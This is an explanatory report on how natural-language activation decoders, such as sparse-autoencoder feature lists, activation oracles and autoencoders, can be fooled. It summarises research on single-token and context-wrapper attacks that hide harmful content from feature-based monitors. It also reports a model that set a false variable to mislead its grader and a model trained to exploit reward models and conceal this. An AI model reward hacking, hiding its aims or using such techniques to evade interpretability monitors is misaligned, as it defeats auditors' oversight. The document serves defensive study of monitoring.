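# Adversarial robustness of natural-language activation decoders

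## What activation decoders do, and what it means to fool one

An activation decoder takes the numbers inside a running language model and describes them in ordinary language. Researchers build decoders because those numbers mean nothing to a human reader, and because the text a model writes only partly shows what it computes. The AI company Anthropic has used one to audit new models before release. A decoder's adversarial robustness is how well its descriptions stay correct when a person or a training process pushes them towards error.

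### Activations, and why auditors read them

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through many layers (32 in Llama3-8B and 42 in Gemma2-9B, two fairly small open models). At each layer, the model produces a long list of numbers for that token, called an activation. The model builds the activation from everything earlier in the text, so it can carry much more than the identity of its own token, such as the topic, a guess about the user's first language, or a rhyme word that will appear only at the end of the next line.

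Activations can carry information that does not appear in a model's written output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports a case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The model was told to complete a programming task without macros. It used a macro anyway and set a variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of the script. A decoder's descriptions of its activations referred to a presumed grader and presented the variable as a trick to mislead that grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output. An auditor with only the transcript would see that the variable was false and might well attribute it to carelessness.

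The evidence for the unwritten reasoning here comes from a decoder, so the finding is only as reliable as the decoder. Researchers get stronger evidence from model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden trait. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 models trained to play the game Taboo, in which each model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The experimenters know the word, so they can mark a decoder's answer right or wrong.

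### Four ways to get English out of an activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a short list of active features from a learned dictionary, which may hold more than a hundred thousand features. The features have no names after training, so a person or another model looks at the texts on which each feature is most active and gives it a short English phrase, called the feature label. The auditor reads a list of these labels.

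Patching needs no training. The researcher takes an activation from the subject model (the model under study) and inserts it at the position of a placeholder word in a second prompt that asks for an explanation. The same model then continues the text. Patchscopes and SelfIE are two early patching methods.

An activation oracle adds training to that arrangement. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about a million examples. Some examples paired activations with questions and known answers, and in others the model had to produce the text just before or after the activation. The auditor supplies activations and a plain-language question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and the oracle returns an answer.

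A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Its verbalizer model writes a description of an activation, and its reconstructor model turns the description back into a vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. The reward does not measure whether the description is true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) criticizes NLAs on this basis, arguing that a sentence can contain enough to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

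| Family | What goes in | What comes out | What the developers trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled SAE features | One activation | A list of active features with their labels | The SAE; the labels come afterwards |
| Patching into explanation prompts | Activations and a prompt | The model's continuation of the prompt | Nothing |
| Activation oracles | Activations and a question | An answer | A language model, on questions and text prediction |
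| Natural language autoencoders | One activation | A short free description | A verbalizer and a reconstructor |

The source of the English matters for robustness. Feature labels exist before anyone looks at the activation under audit, so they cannot adapt to an unusual case. The other three families generate text for each activation. In patching, the subject model itself generates the text, which makes it questionable evidence if that model is under suspicion.

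### When a decoder counts as fooled

In this report, a decoder is fooled when the subject model processes or pursues something harmful but the decoder's description is benign, whether or not anyone intended this. Decoders also make mistakes without any pressure, so a claim that some pressure fools a decoder requires comparing its error rate under that pressure with its ordinary error rate.

"Processes" and "pursues" cover different things. A model that reads a request for help with a poisoning is processing harmful content, which anyone can see from the transcript. A model that sets a variable to mislead its grader is pursuing something, but the transcript may not show what. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, similarly separates three kinds of truth: truths about the input, truths that the activation itself determines, and truths about the whole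 computation, including what the model plans. Only the first kind can be checked against the text. Decoders are therefore easiest to test on content that an auditor could have read anyway, though they are needed mostly for the other two kinds.

A benign description of an activation can be entirely true. Denamganaï points out that many descriptions are true of any one activation, including empty ones such as "the model is processing text". A decoder that answered every question with that sentence would never be wrong, but it would also never reveal a problem.

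### Three causes that look alike

Suppose an auditor reads a decoder's harmless description of a model that is in fact doing something harmful. This could happen for three reasons, which she can't tell apart from the description alone. The harmful content may be absent from the activation she read, so she needs to read a different activation, and a better decoder will not help. The content may be present but unreported, and another decoder or another question might bring it out. Or the decoder may have made a false claim, and she needs some way to check individual sentences.

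Absence has an exact definition in Denamganaï's framework. Let h be the activation, let π′ stand for any forward pass (one complete run of the model over an input), and let A^proc(π′) be the set of accounts true of that pass. The accounts that the activation settles are

A_h(h) = ⋂ { A^proc(π′) : π′ produces h },

in words, the accounts true of every forward pass that would have produced the same vector. If a harmful computation and a harmless one arrive at the same h, no decoder that reads only h can tell them apart. Exact coincidence must be rare, though, and for practical purposes "absent" has to mean something looser: no reasonable reader could recover the content from this vector.

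Whether a description mentions a concept can depend on which layer the decoder reads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known errors in reward models, the models that score answers during training, and to conceal that behavior. An NLA for a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned the particular habits that the training had instilled. Earlier work with SAE features had also failed to find the reward-model concept at the later layers, which makes it more likely that the concept was absent there than that the NLAs missed it, but does not prove it.

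Evidence that content is present has to come from outside the decoder. Experimenters usually get it by training a fresh probe, a simple classifier, on the activations under test. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) treats such a probe as an alternative to the reconstructor for finding out what an activation contains. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe in this way in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They changed one token in each of a set of harmful prompts, which substantially altered the list of active SAE features. A probe for harmfulness, run on the same models' activations, missed at most 2.3 percentage points more of the altered prompts than of the originals, so the content was still present even though the description had changed. A probe's failure to detect content is only weak evidence that the content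 is absent, because a linear probe can miss information that the model stores in a nonlinear form.

Content can also go unreported for more ordinary reasons. An oracle answers the question it is given, and Anthropic warns in its short account of the method that it will not volunteer information nobody asked about. A decoder may also rely on text inversion, which means recovering the text near an activation and answering from that text. Such a decoder can look impressive when the text reveals the answer, but if the text is innocuous and the model's aim is harmful, the description will be innocuous too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that activations hold some information, such as the trigger of an implanted backdoor, in a form no model can put into words.

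Activation decoders commonly make false claims even when nobody is trying to fool them. An NLA description of a couplet about a carrot included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that a reader can catch such errors by checking the transcript, but cannot check claims about internal reasoning this way. A more worrying error was close to what a fooled decoder would produce. On a query about bypassing electronic locks, an activation oracle trained by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a confident but unrelated story about memorable brand names.

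Decoders also make the opposite error, reporting an inference that the subject model never made. In Anthropic's example, a model has registered several facts about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle practiced at guessing demographics might draw that conclusion itself and present it as the model's. It could presumably also attribute an innocent motive to the model that the model does not have.

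*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLA verbalizers to twelve Taboo models. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. At the other positions, the word may have been missing from the activation or the verbalizer may have left it out, and the descriptions alone don't show which.

### Who could cause it, and what each can change

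How much these failures matter depends on who gains from them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative from adversarial contexts for an older kind of explanation, the kind that tells a loan applicant which facts about her counted most towards a refusal. In a cooperative context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want the same thing, as when engineers debug their own model. In an adversarial context, their interests conflict. A bank that must explain its refusal to a customer who may contest it has an incentive to give an explanation she cannot challenge, and no incentive to give her real insight.

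Their adversary is the provider of the explanation, typically the organisation that built the system. With activation decoders, the adversary is often someone else. An auditor may run the decoder herself and want only the truth from it. She is then both provider and recipient, and any adversary acts before the explanation is produced. Li and colleagues, who applied the distinction to SAEs, consider a user who words a prompt so that its features look harmless. Most of the successes described so far are cooperative by this standard. For example, the trainers of the Taboo models taught them to keep a word out of their text but did not try to keep it out of their activations.

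Five parties could bring about a fooled decoder, and each has its hands on something different.

- The writer of the input controls the text, and through the text the activations. This is the easiest position to occupy, since it requires no access to the model's internals, although the search that Li and colleagues ran did use the internals of open models. Their altered prompts still had some effect on other models, but a weaker one.
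- The trainer of the subject model controls its weights, and so the form in which activations hold any given content. The decoder usually stays as it was, because a new verbalizer for every fine-tuned copy would cost more than the audit. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* puts this power to good use by training subject models to be easier to decode. A trainer with other aims could presumably push the opposite way.
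- The subject model cannot edit its weights or the decoder. It can only compute differently, and its activations change when it does. Where the decoder starts life as a copy of the subject model, as NLA verbalizers do, the subject model's earlier training also reaches the decoder.
- The supplier of the decoder's training data shapes what the decoder tends to write. Before the main training of their NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned both halves on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. They write that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and brings in unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. The style of the summaries persisted to the end of training.
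- The writer of feature labels changes only the English. Every number stays the same, and a feature that responds to deception will go on responding to it under the label "formal tone".

One organisation can hold several of these positions. A developer that trains a model, trains its decoder and then publishes the descriptions as evidence of safety is back in the bank's position, and it can choose favourable descriptions without falsifying any. Bordt and colleagues ran four standard explanation algorithms on the same person, decision function and data, and got clearly different accounts of which facts had mattered. A developer has comparable freedom in choosing which layer and token to decode and what question to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording the question alone changed their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. Bordt and colleagues' argument also rests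 on the premise that a complicated decision function generally has no single true reason behind a decision, and so no correct explanation. This premise applies less easily to decoders, because when a model has a secret word there is a correct answer, and a decoder that gives a different one is wrong.

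## Sparse-autoencoder features under small changes of the input

The writer of an input could mislead an auditor who reads labelled SAE features, and the danger depends on how much of the feature list a small change of wording can replace. Li and colleagues measured this in 2025, and several groups have since repeated or extended the work. Large changes in the list are easy to produce, but it is much less clear how often they would lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion.

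### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE processes an activation in two steps. Let h be the activation. The first step turns h into a much longer vector z, which has one entry for each feature in the dictionary, and the second step tries to rebuild h from z:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The expression inside the brackets gives each feature a score, which is high when the activation points in that feature's direction. The function φ then sets most of the scores to zero. In a TopK SAE, φ keeps only the k highest scores. In a JumpReLU SAE, it keeps every score above a threshold learned separately for each feature. Features whose values remain above zero are active, and the value is the feature's strength. The second equation multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength, sums the results, and adds a constant. The output, ĥ, should be close to h.

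Neither equation contains English, so the auditor looks up the label of each active feature, usually starting with the strongest, and reads the labels together as an account of what the model is representing. If the top labels were "infectious disease" and "laboratory equipment" (both invented for this example), she might conclude that the text was about growing a pathogen.

This way of reading assumes that similar content produces a similar list. The function φ makes this assumption risky because a feature is either on the list or off it. When a feature's score is just above the cutoff, a tiny change in h can move the score just below it, which removes the feature's label from the list.

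### A limit on how far the features may move

Li and colleagues define robustness as a limit on this movement. Take a text x₁ with feature vector z₁, and consider every text x₁′ that lies within a small distance ε of x₁. What counts is the worst case among them:

max d_z(z₁, z₁′) over all x₁′ with d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε

If this maximum is low, small changes to the text cannot change the features much. The distance between texts, d_x, is the edit distance, the fewest tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The experiments allowed an edit distance of one, and the attacker could either replace one token or add one at the end.

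Li and colleagues compare two texts by listing the k most active features for each and computing the share that the lists have in common, which they call the concept overlap ratio. The distance d_z is one minus this ratio. In an invented example with k = 5, a text's most active features are A, B, C, D and E. After one word changes, they are A, B, F, G and H. The lists share two of their five features, so the overlap ratio is 0.4 and d_z is 0.6. For a single feature, d_z is 1 if the feature has switched on or off and 0 if it has not.

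In an untargeted attack, the attacker only tries to make the features differ from those of the original text. A targeted attack is meant to make them resemble the features of a chosen, unrelated text, which is closer to what someone hiding a harmful request would want. Li and colleagues tried both kinds on the whole list of features and on single features.

Their subject models were Gemma2-2B and Gemma2-9B, with JumpReLU SAEs, and Llama3-8B, with a TopK SAE. The dictionaries held between about 16,000 and 131,000 features. Four datasets supplied the texts:

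| Dataset | Original texts | Unrelated target texts | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | Benign prompts | 10 to 20 |
| AG News | Business headlines | Sports headlines | 5 to 10 |
| SST2 | Positive review sentences | Negative review sentences | 10 to 20 |
| Art & Science (generated) | Art and humanities | Science and technology | 20 to 30 |

For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, the experiments used 200 pairs of texts, chosen so that the feature lists in each pair initially overlapped by less than 30% (35% for Gemma2-2B). An automated search then looked for the most effective single-token change at each position.

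### What one token could do

In the targeted attacks, one changed token nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated text. For one AdvBench pair, the overlap between a harmful instruction and a harmless question rose from 28.7% to 57.9%. The untargeted attacks had a larger effect and left only 20% to 30% of the original list in place. Li and colleagues say this is because suppressing strong features is generally easier than producing particular new ones.

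The search could flip over 60% of the single features it targeted, and about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off, which is the more useful direction for someone trying to hide something. These percentages don't describe the whole dictionary, because Li and colleagues targeted only features that were active for one text of the pair and inactive for the other, and so were known to be capable of both states.

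Attacks meant to activate the features with the lowest activation for a text consistently failed. Li and colleagues think this is probably because pretrained SAEs contain many dead features, which no input activates.

An attacker could probably do better than these figures. Li and colleagues averaged their results over every position in the text, but an attacker needs only the best one. They also ran everything on a single GPU and expect a longer search to find more effective changes.

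However, none of these figures is a flip rate, which would measure how often a harmful text gets a harmless description. The overlap ratio counts features regardless of their labels, so a list could lose most of its features and still contain one that reveals the harmful content. In an example that Li and colleagues print with its labels, two of the five strongest features stayed among the top five. Measuring the flip rate would require showing a human or model the labels from before and after the change and recording the verdicts.

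### Whether the subject model changed too

Li and colleagues trained four kinds of probe, one for each dataset, including the harmfulness probe mentioned earlier, which checked whether the activations still held the content. Each probe was at least 90% accurate on the original texts. They then ran each probe on 600 altered texts and counted how often it missed the concept. The miss rate rose by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. The largest rise was for positive sentiment in Gemma2-2B, and three of the four probes for Llama3-8B showed no rise. The models' summaries of the altered texts also rarely mentioned the new token.

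Li and colleagues conclude that their attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations. The probe results support a narrower claim, because each probe makes only a yes-or-no classification of a text whose other words are unchanged and still reveal the topic. The rest of the activation could have changed substantially without affecting that classification. However, the narrower claim is the one that matters to an auditor concerned with harmfulness.

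More of the instability seems to come from the subject model in Ladner and Althoff (2026), *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. When they replaced one word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction in 21% of cases. They point out that features can fairly be expected to be stable only where the model itself is stable, and they attribute much of the remaining change in GPT-2's features to the model. GPT-2 is small and old, and the models that Li and colleagues used may well be more stable. Still, the 21% figure is a reason to measure how both the subject model and the SAE respond to a change in the input before attributing the instability to either.

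### Ordinary rewording

An adversarial search looks for the worst case, so Li and colleagues also tested harmless changes. They asked another language model to write 50 variants of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, the variants' feature lists kept between 66% and 73% of the original features.

The highest overlap that a targeted attack reached with an unrelated text was only about 15 percentage points below the overlap between a text and its own synonym variant. An auditor who used overlap to judge whether two texts meant the same thing would therefore have little margin for distinguishing a disguised text from a reworded one.

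Single features held up much better. Li and colleagues applied the synonyms to the features that were most active for each text, and none of them switched off. With the adversarial search, about 90% of the features it tried to switch off did so. Taken together, these numbers suggest that everyday rewording mostly replaces the weaker part of the list, and that it takes a deliberate search to remove the strong features. (The synonyms also failed to switch any selected feature on, but this means little, since the adversarial search had failed at the same task.)

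Ladner and Althoff extended the synonym test to five model families. They used three levels of rewording: a synonym for one content word, synonyms for all content words before a target word, and a full rephrasing by a language model. They compared the 20 strongest features using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared features by the number of different features in the two lists combined. It gives lower values than the overlap ratio. The invented example above has two shared features out of eight in all, so its Jaccard index is 0.25. Averaged over layers, the SAEs scored as follows:

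| Subject model | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The differences between models are at least as striking as the general decline. A Jaccard index of 0.78 corresponds to an overlap ratio of roughly 0.88, so one synonym replaced only about an eighth of the top 20 features in Gemma 2 2B. Li and colleagues found a loss of more than a quarter in the same model, and one plausible reason is that they compared longer lists, which include more weak features. GPT-2 had far less stable features than any other model in the table, so conclusions drawn from its SAEs may not apply to the others. Ladner and Althoff also found that rewording changed the features of transcoders, which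 are similar to SAEs but approximate one of the model's computations instead of reconstructing its activation.

Their paper opens with an example close to a fooled decoder. For a request about cultivating a pathogen, the strongest features were about pathogens. After a small perturbation, the strongest features were about workplace culture, and an auditor relying on them would have let the request through. This single example doesn't show how often such failures occur.

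Changing the text around a request may move features more than changing a word in it. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied 27 SAEs on eight language models with 1,000 prompts. They compared small edits to punctuation and wording with changes to the text around an unchanged request, such as an irrelevant sentence or a formatting wrapper. They read the features at a token inside the unchanged request. In all 27 SAEs, changing the surrounding text produced larger recurring feature changes than the small edits did.

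The changes were also consistent in direction. Mei and Ma picked out features that repeatedly rose or repeatedly fell across several variants of a prompt, then tested them on new variants. These features moved in the expected direction 95% of the time, compared with 76% for randomly chosen features from the same pool. Someone who wanted to suppress a feature might therefore be able to reuse a wrapper that had worked before instead of searching for a new one, although Mei and Ma did not test this.

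They tested whether such changes matter to a safety monitor. They trained linear classifiers to recognise unsafe prompts from the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then froze them. The features that moved regularly affected the classifiers' scores more than ten times as much as other features to which the classifiers gave the same weight. A classifier sometimes judged a prompt correctly in its plain form but misjudged two or more of its ten altered forms. This measure is closer to a flip rate than an overlap ratio is, because it counts wrong decisions, but a classifier makes those decisions, not someone reading labels.

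Some evidence, however, suggests that SAE features can withstand changes to the input. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined features in a model that had to complete sentences with the right person's name. Removing a feature tied to a name weakened the model's preference for that name by 0.89 logits (the units of the model's raw scores) on sentences like those used to train the SAE, and by 0.79 when the places and objects in the sentences were replaced with unfamiliar ones. The features kept most of their influence on average, though some lost more than others. But the names themselves did not change, so the test was less demanding than one that rewords what a feature stands for.

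### Edit distance as a stand-in for meaning

The argument of Li and colleagues needs the altered text to mean nearly the same as the original. They cannot measure meaning directly, so they assume that edit distance tracks it. If d_c is the difference in meaning between two texts, the assumption is that for some positive constants L₁ and L₂,

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

The left half is false for any two sentences that say the same thing in different words, because d_c is zero and d_x is not. The right half is true almost automatically, because edits come in whole tokens. If there is any upper limit to how much two texts can differ in meaning, setting L₂ to that limit satisfies the inequality for every pair. But such a large L₂ allows a single token to change the meaning completely, as the word "not" often does. The assumption only helps if L₂ is small. In support of a small L₂, Li and colleagues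 observe that small changes to a text usually shift its meaning only slightly.

That may hold for typical edits, but an adversarial search picks unusual ones. In several of the published examples, the new token is a fragment of programming code or a foreign word, and it sometimes replaces the verb that indicated what the instruction was about. A faithful description of the altered text should therefore differ somewhat from the original description. The synonym results avoid most of this problem, so they are better evidence of instability even though the measured effects are smaller.

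The texts were also very short. One token is a tenth to a fifth of an AG News headline, but it would be a far smaller share of a prompt of several hundred words. Li and colleagues saw similar trends in all four datasets, including the one with 20 to 30 tokens per text, so the effect does not depend on five-word headlines. Their results do not extend to the long documents and conversations that auditors often examine.

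Another limitation is that they read the features at only one position. They added a short instruction to each text, asking what the sentence was about, and used the activation at the last token, where the content of the sentence is drawn together. The attack therefore had to succeed only there. An auditor who reads features at every token gets a list of features for each one, and an attacker would have to alter every list that mattered.

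One of their experiments did not use the added instruction. They took features with clear labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features, together with the sentences that activated those features most strongly. The search switched the features off at the words where they had been active. In the examples they print, though, each position required a different altered sentence, and no single one silenced a feature everywhere.

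### Strong features and weak ones

The overlap ratio gives every feature on a list equal weight. In the invented example, the overlap fell to 40% because three features of strength 1 were replaced, while the features of strength 9 and 7 stayed. If the two strong features had been replaced instead and the three weak ones had stayed, the overlap would have been higher, at 60%, even though the description would have lost almost everything that mattered.

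A measure that takes feature strength into account correctly ranks losing the strong features as a larger change than losing the weak ones. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026), for example, compares the SAE features of a text and its paraphrase by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two feature vectors point the same way and 0 when they share no active features. With the invented numbers, the similarity is about 0.98 after losing the weak features and about 0.02 after losing the strong ones.

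Weak features account for much of the ordinary turnover in active features. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded which active features dropped out when a text was paraphrased. They found that 94% of the features with scores closest to the cutoff dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. A paraphrase can thus remove a feature from the active set without removing the corresponding content from the activation.

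Huang and colleagues define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it stays active under paraphrase, and they found that rare features were the least sensitive. In their widest GPT-2 SAE, sensitivity averaged 0.96 for common features and 0.59 for rare features, defined as those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations. Rare features scored about as low in Gemma-2-9B (0.65) but much higher in Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.93).

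This pattern is bad for auditing because the content auditors look for is uncommon. A feature for cultivating pathogens would presumably be active on far fewer than 0.5% of activations in ordinary text. Huang and colleagues excluded features that rare from their averages because they had too few examples to measure them reliably.

However, a deliberate attack can still switch off strongly active features. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the untargeted search switched off features that had been chosen for their high activation. An auditor who ignores weak features will avoid much of the noise from everyday rewording, but an attacker can still search for a token that switches off a strong one.

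### Reading the list as an inventory

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) found that adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features active for the noun alone. They tested 200 sequences with up to five adjectives each, and the losses grew as adjectives were added. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so a label missing from a feature list does not mean that the thing it names is absent from the text.

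Many of the lost features had been active in earlier layers, including about 60% of those lost in the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, the small model used for the main results. An auditor who reads several layers may therefore recover some of what a single layer omits. Bolik and colleagues found similar trends in models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they tested only one kind of phrase in a fixed sentence.

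The absence of a label is also weak evidence that a text lacks what the label describes. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write texts similar to those that activated a feature, then checked whether the new texts also activated it. They used an SAE with a million features on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on a standard interpretability test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 were active on a fifth or fewer. Human raters, who did not know which texts were which, judged 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples.

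Of the features that Tian and colleagues tested, 6% were this unreliable. They had already excluded features that were too rare or that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, which removed 79% of the features they sampled from SAEs of this size. An auditor who needs a particular feature therefore can't assume that it is reliable. A feature labelled "harmful requests" might respond to some harmful requests and not others, even with no attacker involved.

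Features can also respond too little to a change that matters. Li and colleagues' framework covers this case, since it requires texts with different meanings to have different features. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches directly for input changes to which an SAE under-responds. If such a change turns a harmless request into a harmful one but the feature list stays the same, the auditor still sees a description of the harmless request.

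### Attempts to make the features steadier

Larger dictionaries do not seem to help. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider, in seven SAE designs. Huang and colleagues varied width and the number of features allowed to be active separately, and in their GPT-2 SAEs nearly all of the decline came from allowing more active features. Raising that number from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features by 15 percentage points but made the rebuilt activations more accurate. A developer who judges an SAE by reconstruction alone would therefore choose the one with less reliable features.

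Huang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that rewards the SAE for keeping a text's active features ranked above competing features when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare GPT-2 features from 0.47 to 0.56, with little loss of reconstruction quality. The gain was under two percentage points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and there was none for Gemma-2-9B. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, instead replace random tokens during training, so that the SAE relies less on words that tend to occur together. They report better performance on unfamiliar data. Neither method has been tested against an adversarial search like the one Li and colleagues used.

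Stability alone is also a poor goal. Ladner and Althoff imagine an SAE that shows the same safe features for every input. It would score perfectly on overlap but reveal nothing about the input. They therefore also require the SAE to be faithful, meaning its reconstruction must stay within a fixed error δ of the true activation for every variant of a text. They use formal verification, which proves a bound for a whole region of activations, whereas a search can only find individual failures.

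Training with this requirement in mind lowered the proven error bound for a GPT-2 SAE by about 90%, but did much less to stabilize the feature list. Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of a text's 20 strongest features across every variant they considered.

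## How feature labels are written and scored

Even a feature list that stayed the same under every rewording would mislead an auditor if its labels were wrong. Dictionaries are far too large for people to label by hand, so language models write most of the labels and also score them. The score measures how well a label predicts where its feature is active. A label can score well even if it omits the one use of the feature that would worry an auditor.

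### From example texts to a label

The method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to label every neuron (a single unit of the network) in GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted it to SAE features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran the subject model and its SAE over ten million tokens of text and recorded where each feature was active. For each feature, they gave another language model, the labeller, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, showing which tokens had activated the feature and how strongly. The labeller then briefly described what the excerpts had in common. A scoring model used this label to predict which excerpts in a different set activated the feature.

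Labelling a million features this way costs about $200. The labeller sees only short excerpts, so Paulo and colleagues expect poor labels for features that depend on longer stretches of text. A deception that builds up over a conversation might well involve such features. Rare features are also hard to label. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, 15% were never active in the ten million tokens, so the labeller had no examples of them.

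### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. A language model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature will be active at each token of a text. If a_t is the true strength at token t, s_t is the predicted strength, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the score is the correlation between the two:

ρ = Σ(a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √[Σ(a_t − ā)² · Σ(s_t − s̄)²]

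It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the true values, and about 0 when the two are unrelated.

The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", so the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad. Suppose a six-token text contains "stop" twice, once after "don't" and once elsewhere. The simulator predicts activity at both places, and the correlation is 0.63. If the text contains only the "stop" after "don't", the same label scores 1. Researchers have usually run simulations on texts that activate the feature, where the second case is more common, so labels that are too broad lose little of their score.

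Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a whole excerpt activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the excerpt are marked, and the scoring model predicts whether the marks are in the right places. Guessing scores about 0.5 on both. The two scores can differ sharply. For example, a label about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scoring model could identify the right words once they were marked, but the label was too vague to show which texts would activate the feature.

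### A label that fits only the strongest examples

One feature that Paulo and colleagues examined responds to the word "buffer". When the labeller was given only the strongest examples, it described a buffer as something that separates or protects, whether in chemistry or computing. When the examples came from the whole range of strengths, the label also covered "buff", in the sense of an enthusiast, and the television character Buffy. On tests that covered the whole range, the narrow label scored 0.80 for fuzzing and 0.74 for detection, while the broader one scored 0.95 and 0.93.

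The choice of test excerpts affects how much an omission lowers a label's score. Paulo and colleagues used 100 excerpts that activated the feature, spread evenly over ten bands of strength, and 100 that did not. In a hypothetical case, every excerpt in the top five bands is about buffers, and half of those in the lower five are about Buffy or enthusiasts. With the narrow label, a scoring model would recognise 75 of the 100 active excerpts. If it also rejected all 100 inactive ones, its accuracy would be 175/200, or 0.875. If the active excerpts came only from the top band, the same label would get a perfect score.

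Suppose the missing use is harmful and fills only the weakest band. The label then gets ten excerpts wrong but still scores 0.95. In Paulo and colleagues' main experiments, three quarters of all labels scored below about 0.86.

Showing the labeller weaker examples usually helps, but not always. For a feature about food and leftovers, the strongest examples produced a clear label that scored 0.89 on both tests. Examples from the whole range led the labeller to write a label about prepositions and articles, which scored little better than guessing.

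### What a high score leaves open

The strongest examples are also a biased sample because they come from one particular collection of texts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most activated single neurons in BERT, an older language model. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in novels, about people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who had seen only one of these collections would have confidently mislabeled the neuron. Across four collections, the neurons the researchers annotated showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

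Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. They attribute it partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which makes the top sentences in almost any direction resemble each other. Random directions produced apparent patterns about as often as neurons did. SAEs are meant to find more meaningful directions than either, so the BERT results may overstate the problem for SAE features. But the labels still depend on what the labeller's text collection contains, and ordinary web text has few examples of a model deceiving its grader.

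Several labels can also fit the same examples equally well. Suppose a feature is active on phishing emails, and the labeller calls it "formal emails that ask the reader to act". The label is true of every example, and it would also do well in detection, because the inactive excerpts are random text and very few of them are formal emails. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that a test with random inactive excerpts cannot show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in a specific context.

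*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) counts features that share a label. Of 722 features labelled by human experts, 82.1% had the same label as at least one other, and "plural nouns" alone covered 101. The experts had labelled many features from the same few areas of grammar, so the percentage is probably lower in a whole dictionary. Sharing a label is harmless when the features have the same function at different layers, but it matters when the label hides a difference between them. The experts' notes suggest that this happened, since they added notes to 70 features and more than half of those notes contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "except".

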